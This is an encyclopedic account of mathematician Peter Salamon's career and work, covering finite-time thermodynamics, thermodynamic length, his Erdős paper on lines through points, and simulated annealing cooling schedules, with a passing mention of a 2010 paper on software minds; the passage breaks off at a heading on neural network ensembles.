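# Peter Salamon: finite-time thermodynamics, optimization and a 2010 paper on software minds

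## Education, posts and the ideas his work starts from

Peter Salamon is a mathematician and emeritus professor at San Diego State University whose main subject is thermodynamics, the science of heat, work and energy. In the 1970s he helped found finite-time thermodynamics, the study of the best performance a process can reach under a fixed duration or rate. He later wrote on optimization, neural networks and the statistics of viral communities. He also appears in the bibliography of an AI safety organisation because in 2010 he co-wrote *Economic Implications of Software Minds*, on which he is listed last of four. The paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its economic subject is not far removed from his other work. According to the biographical note in Andresen and Salamon (2026),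 *The First Half Century of Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, his research "has always revolved around thermodynamics very broadly interpreted", and has extended to machine learning and microbial ecology.

### Training and appointments

Salamon's *Curriculum Vita* lists a B.A. in mathematics from Lindenwood College in 1971, an M.S. in mathematics from Drexel University in 1972 and a Ph.D. in chemical physics from the University of Chicago in March 1978. His supervisor at Chicago was R. Stephen Berry, a chemical physicist who worked on atomic collisions and clusters of molecules and later served as home secretary of the US National Academy of Sciences. In Berry, Salamon and Andresen (2020), *How It All Began*, Salamon recalls arriving with a plan to work out the differential geometry of thermodynamics, treating the equilibrium states of a substance as points on a curved surface and studying its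 shape. Berry took him on in the spring of 1973 and asked whether he could include time as well, a request that led to finite-time thermodynamics.

Salamon started a postdoctoral fellowship in chemistry at Tel Aviv before he received his doctorate in chemistry, and the fellowship lasted until July 1979. He then spent a year as visiting assistant professor of mathematics at Arizona State. In August 1980 he joined the mathematics faculty at San Diego State as a visitor, becoming associate professor a year later and full professor in August 1984. He spent the academic year 1986–87 at the Ørsted Institute in Copenhagen and the second half of 1987 in theoretical physics at Heidelberg on a Humboldt fellowship. In 1993–94 he held guest professorships at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen and the physics institute in Odense.

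Published accounts differ on whether Salamon has retired. The 2026 volume describes him as a professor at San Diego State from 1980 "to the present", but San Diego State University's *Mathematics Faculty* page lists him among its retired staff as "Professor Emeritus (1980-2015)". The university is the better authority on its own appointments. Salamon still offered students office hours after 2015; his home page, which he last updated in October 2018, lists four a week for that autumn.

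The CV lists over 150 refereed papers, one monograph and four co-edited volumes. It also lists Salamon as a corresponding member of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and the recipient of the 1999 "Monty" for the College of Sciences. According to San Diego State University's *And the Monty Goes To* (2012), the university's alumni association gives this award each year to one outstanding faculty member from each college.

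### Telluride and the Gordon conferences

Salamon also organised meetings for his field. Researchers in finite-time thermodynamics had held workshops at the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado in 1981 and 1983, and the second was so popular that nobody wanted to skip a year, but Aspen had no room in 1984. Berry and colleagues give two slightly different memories of what came next. Berry remembered Salamon suggesting Telluride, a town in the San Juan Mountains that they both knew. Salamon remembers finding the proof of a new theorem while driving home from the 1983 workshop and wanting a meeting about where it might lead. He organised one with the help of Bjarne Andresen, a Danish physicist on sabbatical with him in San Diego.

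Eighteen scientists came to that first workshop. According to Telluride Science, the organisation that grew from it, Salamon negotiated the use of the local high school, applied for grants, recruited new organisers and, in January 1985, incorporated the centre as a non-profit. Telluride Science names Berry and Salamon as its founders, while the editors' biographies in Berry, Salamon and Andresen (2022), *Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, also include Andresen. Salamon was the centre's first president from 1984 to 1986 according to his CV, or through 1987 according to Telluride Science's history. The centre now hosts more than 50 workshops a year in fields beyond thermodynamics, from biomedicine to quantum computing, and draws over 1,400 scientists, according to Telluride Science's *About* page.

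In the 1990s Salamon helped to start a second series, on "Modern Developments in Thermodynamics", under the Gordon Research Conferences, an American organiser of small specialist meetings. He lists himself as co-chair of the first meeting and chair of the second. The organiser's records also list him as chair of the second, in February 1997, but name only John S. Shiner as chair of the first, at Kloster Irsee in October 1994. The programme for the first meeting lists Salamon as a speaker in the closing session. It also includes a session on the thermodynamics of algorithms, in which Lars Kai Hansen, Salamon's co-author on neural networks, spoke about combining several networks.

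### The problem of Grünbaum

Salamon wrote one paper, unrelated to heat, with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had so many collaborators that mathematicians count their distance from him in co-authorships, and Salamon's Erdős number is one.

The problem came from the geometer Branko Grünbaum, who asked which numbers of lines are possible when *n* points are placed in a plane and a straight line is drawn through every pair. If all the points lie on one line, the number is 1. If no three lie on a line, every pair gives its own line and the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the largest possible. Erdős (1972), in *On a problem of Grünbaum*, had settled the upper part of the range. Above some multiple of *n*^(3/2), every number up to the maximum occurs except the maximum minus 1 and the maximum minus 3. The maximum minus 1 is impossible because even the smallest change, making three points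 collinear, merges three lines into one and so removes two lines.

Salamon and Erdős (1988), in *The Solution to a Problem of Grünbaum*, completed the list for all sufficiently large *n*. They sorted the arrangements into what they called bands. In band *k*, the line with the most points (the big line) contains *n* − *k* of them, leaving *k* off it. Such an arrangement can have at most *k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 1 lines, with one for each pairing of an off-line point with a point on the big line, one for each pair of off-line points, and the big line itself. They got smaller numbers by sliding a point along the big line until it hit a line through two of the off-line points. Three lines then become one, so the count drops by two. Starting with three off-line points in a row also allows drops of three, which fills in most of the remaining values. The sliding stops at *k*(*n* − *k*)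 − *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 1, which earlier work had shown to be a lower limit. Within each of these low bands, every value occurs except the top minus 1 and the top minus 3.

With 100 points the first few bands work out as follows.

| Points off the big line | Possible numbers of lines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 196, 198 |
| 3 | 289, 290, 291, 293, 295 |

No arrangement of 100 points gives 150 or 197 lines. As *k* grows, the bands widen and the gaps between them shrink, until neighbouring bands meet at about *k* = √*n*. From there, every value occurs up to the maximum minus 4. By the formulas, this unbroken run starts at 856 lines for 100 points, where the maximum is 4,950. The result also showed that the constant Erdős had left open in 1972 is 1, so the run starts at about *n*^(3/2) lines.

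Salamon and Erdős proved the result only for "sufficiently large" *n*. They could not say how large *n* has to be, because their proof that bands with many off-line points never extend down into the gaps uses a theorem of József Beck that contains an unspecified constant. They thought the threshold was probably small and left the cases below it open.

Salamon and Erdős also noted that the possible values, plotted on a line, look like an atom's spectrum, the set of separate energies it can have. They expected the resemblance to help with simulated annealing, a random search for good solutions modeled on how matter cools. They closed by asking for the "density of states", the number of arrangements that produce each value. A reader needs a little thermodynamics to follow that analogy or nearly anything else Salamon wrote.

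### Heat, entropy and the work that can be had

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something colder. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, studied steam engines in the 1820s and found a limit that applies to all heat engines. An engine that draws heat at temperature T₁ and rejects it at a lower temperature T₂, both in kelvin, can convert at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. Between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is one half. Andresen, Salamon and Berry begin from this result in *Thermodynamics in finite time*, a 1984 article for physicists in general.

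The reason is entropy. A body at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it takes in heat Q, and loses Q/T when it gives up that heat. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. Suppose the engine draws 1,000 joules at 600 K. The hot side loses 1,000/600, or about 1.67, joules per kelvin of entropy. The cold side must gain at least as much, which at 300 K takes 500 joules of rejected heat and leaves at most 500 joules for work. If the engine is imperfect and total entropy rises by, say, 0.5 joules per kelvin, it must reject a further 0.5 × 300 = 150 joules, and the work falls to 350. This rise in total entropy is called entropy production, and it measures how irreversible a process is.

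A process with no entropy production is reversible. Heat flows only from hotter to colder, and any such flow produces entropy, because the same heat Q adds more entropy at the lower temperature than it removes at the higher one. An engineer can reduce this entropy production by making the temperature difference smaller, but the heat then moves more slowly, and with no difference it doesn't flow at all. A real system would therefore need infinite time to carry out a reversible process, which Andresen and colleagues illustrate with a factory that makes cars infinitely slowly. For the same reason, an engine running at Carnot's limit delivers zero power.

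Carnot's fraction applies to an engine between two reservoirs. For a single object, such as a tank of hot water or compressed gas, the corresponding quantity is the availability, which European engineers call exergy: the most work that can come out of a system as it settles into equilibrium with its surroundings. Andresen, in *Tools of Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, gives it as

A = U + P₀V − T₀S − Σ μ₀ᵢNᵢ

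Here U is the system's internal energy, V its volume, S its entropy and Nᵢ the amount of each chemical component. P₀, T₀ and μ₀ᵢ are the pressure, temperature and chemical potentials of the surroundings. Availability therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the system's state. A kilogram of water just below boiling gives off about 335 kilojoules as it cools to a room at 20 °C, but its availability is only about 39 kilojoules, and it would be zero in a room as hot as the water.

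Real processes deliver less work than this. The work obtained equals the drop in availability minus T₀ times the entropy produced. Andresen traces this equation to Richard Tolman and Paul Fine in 1948 and describes it as putting a figure on the "price of haste". The 150 joules missing from the engine above are an example of this loss. The equation gives the loss exactly, whereas traditional thermodynamics establishes only that it cannot be negative.

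### The Boltzmann weight

So far temperature has been a property of large bodies. Salamon's work on optimization uses it in a second way, as a dial that sets how often a system is found in each of its possible states. The link is again entropy, now as a matter of counting. If a system has N equally likely arrangements, its entropy is ln N, the natural logarithm of N, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. (The general formula, for states with unequal probabilities pᵢ, is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.)

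When a small system in contact with a large reservoir at temperature T is in a state of energy E, the reservoir has given up that energy, and by the rule for heat its entropy has fallen by E/T. Since entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, the number of arrangements of the reservoir is multiplied by exp(−E/T). The probability of finding the small system in that particular state is proportional to this factor, which is called the Boltzmann weight.

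If two states differ in energy by one unit, the upper state is 0.90 times as likely as the lower one at T = 10, so the energy difference hardly matters. The ratio falls to 0.37 at T = 1 and to about one in 22,000 at T = 0.1.

The number of states at each energy also matters. If a thousand states share the upper energy and only one has the lower, then at T = 1 the system is about 370 times likelier to be in one of the thousand than in the single best state. At T = 0.1, the best state is about 22 times likelier than the other thousand combined. The number of states at each energy is the density of states that Salamon and Erdős wanted for their points and lines. E need not be an energy. In simulated annealing, it is the score of a candidate solution, with lower scores being better, and T is a number that the programmer sets and lowers.

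## Finite-time thermodynamics and the cost of speed

A reversible limit helps an engineer only if a real machine can come close to it. In the early 1970s Berry and his colleague Margaret Fels followed a car from ore to scrap, comparing the energy used at each stage with the thermodynamic minimum. They expected the largest gaps to show where the most energy could be saved. A reader of the study objected that the minimum assumed infinitely slow processes, and asked who would wait for a car from a manufacturer that worked reversibly. According to Berry and colleagues, Berry recalled this challenge as the trigger for finite-time thermodynamics. A large gap might come from poor design or from the need to finish on time, and the reversible limit gives no way to separate the two.

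The work began in Chicago in 1975, two years after the oil crisis. Andresen had come on a Danish grant to study atomic collisions, but within a week Berry and Salamon had persuaded him to work on their problem instead. A year later he had to tell the foundation that he had done none of the research it had funded. Abraham Nitzan, a postdoctoral researcher across town, joined them.

Their first four papers came out in 1977, after two years of argument with referees and editors. Andresen recalls that some colleagues urged journals to reject without reading any paper with "finite-time thermodynamics" in the title. Salamon doubts he would have survived the rejections without Berry's support.

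### Who had the idea first

Also in 1975, Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn of the University of British Columbia published a short paper on the efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power. They tell its story in Andresen and Salamon's anniversary volume. Ahlborn had remarked that Carnot's efficiency is just an energy budget and has nothing to do with running an engine that delivers power. Curzon, who liked puzzles, came back a few days later with a formula. Two journals rejected the paper. The *American Journal of Physics* accepted it, although the referee doubted its relevance.

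Salamon remembers learning of this paper from a referee, who rejected the Chicago group's work as new physics but thought it might be suitable as physics education. Other accounts give Curzon and Ahlborn a larger role. Andresen (2011), in *Current Trends in Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, calls their paper the "immediate inspiration" for the field. Andresen and Salamon (2025), in *The First Fifty Years of Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, the editorial to the anniversary volume, date the field from Curzon and Ahlborn's paper and describe their own first paper as the first to take up the idea and name it. If Salamon's memory is right, the group was already at work when it learned of the formula.

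Curzon and Ahlborn were not the first to find it either. Calvo Hernández, Roco and colleagues (2015), in *The maximum power efficiency 1−√τ*, list four predecessors: Reitlinger, Yvon, Chambadal and Novikov. Jacques Yvon's version, in a conference paper of the 1950s, went almost unnoticed for twenty years, according to *Continuity and boundary conditions in thermodynamics* (2014). Chambadal and Novikov both wrote in 1957 about nuclear power stations. In the anniversary volume, Anatoly Tsirlin and two co-authors explain that owners of such stations care more about power than efficiency because the stations are expensive to build and comparatively cheap to fuel. The Chicago group can claim the name and the general question, which they asked about any process with a deadline.

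### The efficiency at maximum power

The engine in these papers is internally reversible and loses work only because heat needs a temperature difference to flow in and out. Morton Rubin, who also worked with Berry, later named such engines endoreversible. The formula takes a few lines to derive if the heat is assumed to flow steadily, a simplification Alexis De Vos introduced in 1985.

Let the hot reservoir be at Th and the engine's hot side at a lower temperature T₁. The engine's cold side is at T₂, above the cold reservoir at Tc. Heat enters at the rate K(Th − T₁) and leaves at the rate K(T₂ − Tc), where K is the conductance of the walls. Since the inside produces no entropy, the heat entering divided by T₁ equals the heat leaving divided by T₂. The efficiency is Carnot's, but with the inner temperatures: 1 − r, where r = T₂/T₁. Solving these equations for the heat intake gives (K/2)(Th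 − Tc/r), and the power is

P = (K/2)(Th − Tc/r)(1 − r)

If r = Tc/Th, the engine has Carnot's efficiency and no power, because no heat flows. If r = 1, heat runs straight through and does no work. The power peaks in between, where r = √(Tc/Th), and the efficiency there is

η = 1 − √(Tc/Th)

Between 600 K and 300 K, this efficiency is 29.3%, compared with Carnot's 50%. The engine works between about 512 K and 362 K, and the rest of the temperature difference is across the walls. The efficiency does not depend on the walls' conductance, even if the two walls conduct differently.

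An owner can still raise the efficiency above 29.3% by running the engine more slowly. At 40% efficiency, the same engine delivers 78% of its maximum power on 57% of the fuel. In 1981, Salamon and Nitzan worked out how a power station that buys heat and sells work should operate. If fuel is free, it should run at maximum power. If the prices of heat and work are proportional to their availability, it should minimise the loss of availability. At prices in between, the best operating point lies between these two.

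### Potentials for a process with a deadline

The first of the 1977 papers treats a "step-Carnot" cycle. The gas goes through the cycle in a finite number of small, sudden pressure changes, relaxing towards the new pressure at a finite rate after each one. Berry later called the model "very artificial", but it gave the cycle a duration that the group could use in calculations.

The second paper, with Salamon as first author, is more general. A thermodynamic potential is a function of a system's state whose change gives the most work a process can deliver under some constraint. Without a constraint no such function exists, because the work done by an expanding gas, the sum of P dV, depends on the path. At constant pressure, dP is zero, so adding V dP doesn't change the work. P dV + V dP equals the change in PV, which depends only on the end states. Traditional thermodynamics builds its potentials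 in much this way, using a method called the Legendre transform.

The constraint can hold a combination of variables constant instead of a single one. Andresen gives the example of a spherical balloon with constant surface tension in air at pressure Pₑ. The quantity (P − Pₑ)V^(1/3) stays fixed as the balloon grows. Adding a suitable multiple of this quantity's change, which is zero, turns P dV into the exact change in ½V(3P − Pₑ). This change is the work of pushing back the air plus the work of stretching the surface.

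Salamon, Andresen and Berry extended the procedure to constraints that contain time. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a function of state exists whose changes equal the maximum work under the constraint. An engineer who knew this function could calculate a realistic limit without first finding the best path, but the function itself can be hard to find.

Andresen, Rubin and Berry later took a similar approach in defining a finite-time availability. It is the maximum, over all processes that finish in the allowed time, of the drop in ordinary availability minus the work lost to entropy production. The required final state may be unreachable if the allowed time is very short. More time doesn't always help, because heat leaking from the system to its surroundings can reduce the obtainable work to zero if the wait is long enough.

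### Thermodynamic length

Salamon's original plan, a geometry of equilibrium states, came back into the work through the chemist Frank Weinhold. In 1975 Weinhold took the internal energy U as a function of the extensive variables Xᵢ, those that double when the system doubles, such as entropy and volume. He used the second derivatives of U to define the distance between neighbouring states:

dL² = Σ (∂²U/∂Xᵢ∂Xⱼ) dXᵢ dXⱼ

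Adding up dL along a path gives its thermodynamic length L. The entropy S, as a function of energy and the other extensive variables, also gives a length, with −∂²S/∂Xᵢ∂Xⱼ in place of the derivatives of U. The energy version measures lost availability, and the entropy version measures entropy production.

It took until 1983 for Salamon and Berry to show what the length was good for. Deffner and Bonança (2020), in *Thermodynamic control*, retrace the argument. To move a system along a path, the surroundings must keep slightly ahead of it, as a heater must be a little hotter than the thing it heats. (Hence the result's nickname, the horse–carrot theorem.) Suppose the system trails its surroundings by a time ε, its relaxation time. The mismatch between them is then proportional to the system's speed. The rate of loss is the mismatch times the speed, or ε(dL/dt)². For a path of given length and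 duration, the total loss is smallest at constant speed, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. With duration τ, the availability lost is therefore at least

L²ε/τ

Halving the time doubles the minimum loss, and the best schedule keeps thermodynamic speed constant. Salamon later used this constant-speed rule for cooling schedules in simulated annealing.

The derivation assumes that the system is always in equilibrium internally and stays close to equilibrium with its surroundings. It keeps only the first term of an expansion in the mismatch between the two, so the 1983 formula is at most a guide for a process far from equilibrium. The relaxation time is an average over the process, so it can change with the schedule, as Deffner and Bonança point out. If the process isn't endoreversible, the bound uses the shortest distance between the end states instead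 of the length of the actual path. Andresen describes a later version that relaxes some of these conditions. In that version, the best schedule produces entropy at a constant rate when time is measured in relaxation times, and constant thermodynamic speed is the first approximation to that schedule.

### Heating a body in steps

Many processes move in steps, with the system reaching equilibrium after each. For a process with N steps and thermodynamic length L, entropy production is at least about L²/(2N), and it is lowest when all steps have the same thermodynamic length.

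A body of constant heat capacity C shows how good the approximation is. When it is heated from T to 2T in one step, by contact with a reservoir at 2T, it gains C ln 2 = 0.693C of entropy. The reservoir gives up heat CT at temperature 2T and loses 0.5C of entropy, so the total rises by 0.193C. Each small change in temperature contributes √C dT/T to the thermodynamic length, so the full length is √C ln 2 and steps of equal length have equal temperature ratios. Ten such steps, each raising the temperature by about 7.2%, produce 0.0235C of entropy.

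| Steps | Heating from T to 2T | Cooling from 2T to T | L²/(2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193C | 0.307C | 0.240C |
| 10 | 0.0235C | 0.0246C | 0.0240C |
| 100 | 0.00240C | 0.00241C | 0.00240C |

With one step, the formula is off by about a quarter, and for heating it overestimates the true value, so it isn't a strict lower bound. With ten steps, it is off by about 2%.

Most of the saving comes from having more steps. Ten equal temperature increments would produce 0.0244C of entropy, only 4% more than the best arrangement. Spacing matters more over a wider temperature range. For a tenfold rise in temperature, ten equal increments produce 0.342C, while ten steps with equal temperature ratios produce 0.246C.

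Thermodynamic length can be used to design more efficient distillation columns. A conventional column takes in all its heat at the bottom and releases it at the top, and liquid and vapour come to equilibrium on a series of trays in between. Andresen reports calculations for a 72-tray column separating benzene from toluene. Adding or removing heat at every tray, so that the trays are equally spaced in thermodynamic length, cuts the availability used by a factor of four. Piping that many trays separately would be awkward. A simpler design links the heat exchangers in two chains, needs only four extra holes in the column, and loses just 12% of the reduction in entropy production.

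### The engineers' objection

Many engineers were unimpressed by finite-time thermodynamics. Moran (1998), in *On second-law analysis and the failed promise of finite-time thermodynamics*, even advised reviewers and editors on how to handle articles from the field. The same year, D. P. Sekulic attacked the endoreversible engine as resting on a fallacious argument. Sekulic's own engine drew heat from a fluid that cooled as it flowed through the heat exchanger, so the heat source had no single temperature. Gyftopoulos (2002) wrote of the Curzon–Ahlborn formula's "lack of connection to power producing processes".

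Andresen (2001), in *Comment on "A fallacious argument in the finite time thermodynamic concept of endoreversibility"*, replied that Sekulic's criticism applied to a different model from the one he claimed to refute. The endoreversible model of a steam plant treats the steam as a reservoir at fixed temperature and excludes the flames that heat it. Andresen also wrote that endoreversible engines were only ever simple examples, and that the general theory doesn't need them. A plant that runs more slowly can exceed the maximum-power efficiency, so that efficiency is not an upper limit.

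Real plants do exceed it. The temperatures and observed efficiencies below come from *On Optimization of a Non-Endorreversible Curzon-Ahlborn Cycle*, and the other two columns follow from the formulas.

| Nuclear plant | Temperatures | Carnot | 1 − √(Tc/Th) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almaraz II, Spain | 290 K, 600 K | 51.7% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Sizewell B, UK | 288 K, 581 K | 50.4% | 29.6% | 36.3% |
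| Cofrentes, Spain | 289 K, 562 K | 48.6% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Heysham, UK | 288 K, 727 K | 60.4% | 37.1% | 40.0% |

The square-root formula comes much closer than Carnot's to the plants' observed efficiencies, and Calvo Hernández and colleagues call such agreement striking. But it is weak evidence that the endoreversible model describes these plants, because models that don't involve time give the same formula. If a reversible engine runs between two equal bodies, initially at 600 K and 300 K, until their temperatures meet at 424 K, the work obtained is 29.3% of the heat taken from the hot body, the same percentage that the square-root formula gives. Lavenda (2006) uses a similar argument to conclude that Curzon and Ahlborn's analysis has nothing to do with power at finite rates.

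That goes too far, since the derivation from heat flow is also valid, but the formula is less universal than it looks. Tsirlin and his co-authors note that the conductances drop out only if heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference. Calvo Hernández and colleagues describe another model, by Massimiliano Esposito and others, that assumes no particular law of heat flow. For an engine running between 600 K and 300 K, that model's efficiency at maximum power can be anywhere from 25% to 33.3%, depending on how the losses divide between the hot and cold sides.

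The engineers had the better case on the design of real machines. Andresen conceded in 2011 that nobody would base a real engine or refrigerator on such simple models. The group's best-known engine proposal was never adopted. Michael Mozurkewich and Berry had calculated that a petrol engine could deliver 8 to 15% more work per cycle with a different piston motion. The main change was to move the piston very fast at the start of the power stroke, before the hot gas lost heat to the cylinder walls, which required about ten times the acceleration of a conventional piston. When Andresen took the idea to General Motors, the head of the department replied that people were happily buying the current cars. Berry admitted that the group never found a practical way to produce the motion.

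The objection is weaker against thermodynamic length, which doesn't depend on the endoreversible engine and can be used to determine specifically where in a process losses should occur. Denton (2002), in *Thermal cycles in classical thermodynamics and nonequilibrium thermodynamics in contrast with finite time thermodynamics*, traced many of the disagreements to differing assumptions, and the exchange with Sekulic fits that description.

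### From steam to single molecules

For more than twenty years few physicists outside the field took much notice of thermodynamic length. Deffner and Bonança credit its revival to Gavin Crooks, who rebuilt it from statistical mechanics. Crooks (2008), in *Measuring thermodynamic length*, starts from the probabilities p of a system's microscopic states. The length of a path becomes

L = ∫ √( Σ (dp/dt)²/p ) dt

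where the sum runs over the states. Crooks describes this as counting the natural fluctuations along the path. Two states are close together if ordinary jitter makes them hard to tell apart. The underlying metric is the Fisher information, which statisticians use to measure how precisely data can fix an unknown parameter. Salamon, James Nulton and Berry had already published a statistical version in 1985, which Crooks cites. Crooks also showed how to measure the length in a computer simulation, with an existing method for calculating free energies, and stressed that his definition works for very small systems, where the older ones can fail.

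Researchers can now experiment on such systems. They have pulled single RNA molecules open with laser tweezers and let them refold. They recovered less work than they had put in, and the shortfall grew with pulling speed. Andresen finds that this agrees well with the 1983 bound.

The first quantum engines in the field date from 1992. They used a set of oscillators or spins as the working substance instead of a gas, and their efficiency at maximum power was again 1 − √(Tc/Th). Salamon later worked on such engines with the chemist Ronnie Kosloff. In 2018 they published a paper with Andrea Insinga and Andresen on the cycles that quantum engines settle into, and in 2020 they published one with Roie Dann on an engine made from a single qubit, which is a two-level quantum system.

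Thermodynamic length also has a quantum form. In *Geometric optimisation of quantum thermodynamic processes*, Abiuso, Miller and colleagues (2020) derive a minimum loss of (k_BT/2N)ℒ² for a process with a large number of steps N, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and ℒ is an angle between the initial and final states. For a two-state memory that starts out equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and ends up certain to hold 0, the angle is π/2. Resetting it in ten steps therefore wastes at least about 0.12 k_BT, on top of the k_BT ln 2 that even a reversible reset requires. Abiuso and colleagues also find that creating quantum coherence, a superposition of energy states, always lowers efficiency in slow processes.

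Control theorists also look for "shortcuts to adiabaticity", fast processes that end in the same state as an infinitely slow one. Most of them need extra control fields, which are demanding to implement. Deffner and Bonança propose thermodynamic length and related methods as a less demanding way to plan such processes, though for isolated quantum systems they assume weak driving instead of slow change.

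After fifty years, the field's name no longer fits it well. Tsirlin and his co-authors observe that most of its problems do not involve time and would prefer "thermodynamics with non-zero flows". Andresen and Salamon have some sympathy with another proposal, "finite-resource thermodynamics", but defend time as a special quantity. They still lack an accounting method that would show how much of the loss in a real process each constraint makes unavoidable.

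## Simulated annealing, neural network ensembles and viral diversity

In the late 1980s Salamon applied thermodynamic length to simulated annealing, in which the cost E of a candidate solution takes the place of energy. The method suits problems with too many candidates to check one by one, such as all the routes through a hundred cities. The search starts from a random candidate and repeats four steps:

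1. Make a small random change, such as reversing part of the route, and work out the change in cost, ΔE.
2. If the cost falls or stays the same, keep the change.
3. If the cost rises, keep the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T). Otherwise, undo it.
4. Lower the artificial temperature T a little.

Sometimes accepting a worse candidate lets the search escape from a local minimum, a candidate that no single change improves. In 1990 Karl Heinz Hoffmann and Salamon analysed a tiny example with scores of 0, 1 and 3, where lower is better. No move leads directly from 1 to 0, so a search at 1 must first go up by 2 to reach 3. If it accepted only improvements, it would stay at 1 for ever. It accepts the upward move 37% of the time at temperature T = 2, but only 2% of the time at T = 0.5, so fast cooling can easily trap it at 1.

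The acceptance rule dates from 1953, when Nicholas Metropolis and four co-authors used it to simulate matter at a fixed temperature. If T stays fixed for long enough, the search visits each candidate in proportion to its Boltzmann weight.

Salamon did not invent simulated annealing. In *Simulated Annealing* (1993), Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis credit Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi, who published it in 1983, and Vladimír Černý, who published it in 1985. In *Thermodynamical Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1985), Černý wrote that he was surprised how close such a simple algorithm came to the shortest route. EncycloSearch lists earlier versions by Pincus in 1970 and by Khachaturyan and co-authors from 1979.

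### Cooling at constant thermodynamic speed

Simulated annealing requires a cooling schedule, and the simplest schedules are fixed in advance. Linear cooling subtracts the same amount from the temperature T at every step, and exponential cooling multiplies T by the same factor. Logarithmic cooling sets T = c/ln(t + 1), where t is the number of steps so far. Of the three, only logarithmic cooling has been proven to reach the best solution, provided that c is at least as large as the highest barrier and the run is infinitely long. With c = 10, it takes about 485 million steps to reach T = 0.5.

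In 1988 Salamon, James Nulton and four co-authors proposed a schedule that adapts to the problem during the run:

dT/dt = −vT/(ε√C)

Here C is the heat capacity, the rate at which the average cost changes with temperature, and ε is the relaxation time, the number of steps the search needs to settle after a small change in T. The programmer chooses a constant v, the thermodynamic length covered in each relaxation time. Cooling therefore slows where the search settles slowly or where the average cost changes quickly with temperature. Doubling ε or quadrupling C halves the cooling rate.

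The same rule has a statistical form, which Andresen (1996), in *Finite-Time Thermodynamics and Simulated Annealing*, gives as

(⟨E⟩ − E_eq(T))/σ = v

The average cost ⟨E⟩ stays v standard deviations above E_eq(T), the value it would settle to at the current temperature, where the standard deviation σ measures natural fluctuations in cost. Two schedules that programmers had chosen for other reasons are special cases of this one. It reduces to exponential cooling if C and ε are constant, and to logarithmic cooling if ε grows as exp(a/T) and C as 1/T².

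The argument that this schedule is the best is less secure. Constant thermodynamic speed minimises entropy production, at least for slow processes. Andresen connects this to computing by treating each evaluation of the cost as a question that produces one bit of entropy, so producing the least entropy means making the fewest evaluations. But a programmer wants a low final cost, and the analogy doesn't guarantee that the schedule with the least entropy production will give one. *A comparison of simulated annealing cooling strategies* (Nourani and Andresen, 1998) describes the original claim as a conjecture. Salamon and Hoffmann found an exception when they minimised the average cost at a set finishing time in their small example. The best schedule for long runs was logarithmic, and its thermodynamic speed fell during the run.

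### Many searchers at once

The schedule needs values for C and ε, which the programmer doesn't know in advance. Averaging over the recent history of a single search works badly, because the search may have changed a lot in a few steps. Salamon and his co-authors instead ran many searches in parallel, all at the same temperature. The heat capacity C is then the variance of the cost across the searches, divided by T².

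To estimate the relaxation time, ε, the program counts every attempted move between cost levels, including rejected ones, and converts the counts into probabilities. It then multiplies the probability of each upward move by exp(−ΔE/T), which gives a table of transition probabilities at temperature T. The table's largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to equilibrium. The second largest, λ₂, gives the slowest rate of approach to equilibrium, and ε = −1/ln λ₂. If λ₂ is 0.99, the relaxation time is about 100 steps.

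Salamon's group also used a simpler approximation for ε. Nourani and Andresen found that the two estimates agree at high temperatures, but that the approximation drops sharply at low temperatures. This happens because it misses regions of the search space behind high barriers. An estimate that is too low makes the schedule cool too quickly, just when the search is most likely to get stuck.

Ruppeiner, Pedersen and Salamon (1991), in *Ensemble approach to simulated annealing*, give two further reasons to use many searchers. One is to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computer time. A million steps, for example, could go to ten searches of 100,000 steps or a hundred of 10,000. The other is to learn about the problem by measuring how much the searchers' solutions differ. They tested the approach on splitting random graphs into two parts.

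Collecting all these statistics takes a lot of computing time. In *Analytic Constant Thermodynamic Speed-Cooling Strategies in Simulated Annealing*, Andresen and Gordon (1993) replaced them with a formula that treats the problem as a collection of parts with two states each. The formula closely reproduced the schedules that Salamon's group and George Ruppeiner had obtained for graph partitioning, but programmers can use it only where they have reason to think this simple model fits.

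### Tests against simpler schedules

Nourani and Andresen compared the schedules on Hoffmann and Salamon's small example and on a search through 14 × 14 matrices of zeros and ones for the largest permanent, a quantity like the determinant but with every term added. The search minimized a value that ranged from −9 down to −129, the best possible.

In a run of 1,510 steps on the matrix problem, only constant-speed cooling reached −129. Logarithmic cooling led briefly, then got caught in a local minimum. It finished far from the best value, as did linear and exponential cooling. Constant-speed cooling also produced the least entropy on this problem in runs of 13,673, 141 and 53 steps. A later version by Andresen and Jeffrey Gordon, which doesn't assume the search stays close to equilibrium, did better than the original in the shorter runs.

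The entropy results are a weak test, since the schedule was designed to minimise entropy production. Reaching −129 is better evidence, but it comes from one problem at one run length. The comparison also gave each schedule the same number of steps rather than the same computer time, so it left out the time needed to estimate C and ε.

The advantage of constant-speed cooling over logarithmic cooling may also depend on the length of the run. Andresen and Gordon report that constant-speed cooling did better in the 1988 comparison by Salamon's group, which used fairly short runs. In Ruppeiner's much slower runs, of about 100,000 steps, the constant-speed schedule followed a logarithmic curve very closely.

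Salamon, Sibani and Frost (2002) later brought this work together with other theory scattered across research articles in *Facts, Conjectures, and Improvements for Simulated Annealing*, a 150-page monograph for novices and specialists. The "Facts" part has one chapter on equilibrium statistical mechanics, the physics behind the analogy, and one on how finite Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, settle to equilibrium. Much of the advice on running a search, including some of Salamon's own contributions, comes under the more cautious heading "Improvements and Conjectures". It covers ensembles of searchers, the best ensemble size, the choice of moves and acceptance rules.

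### Neural networks that vote

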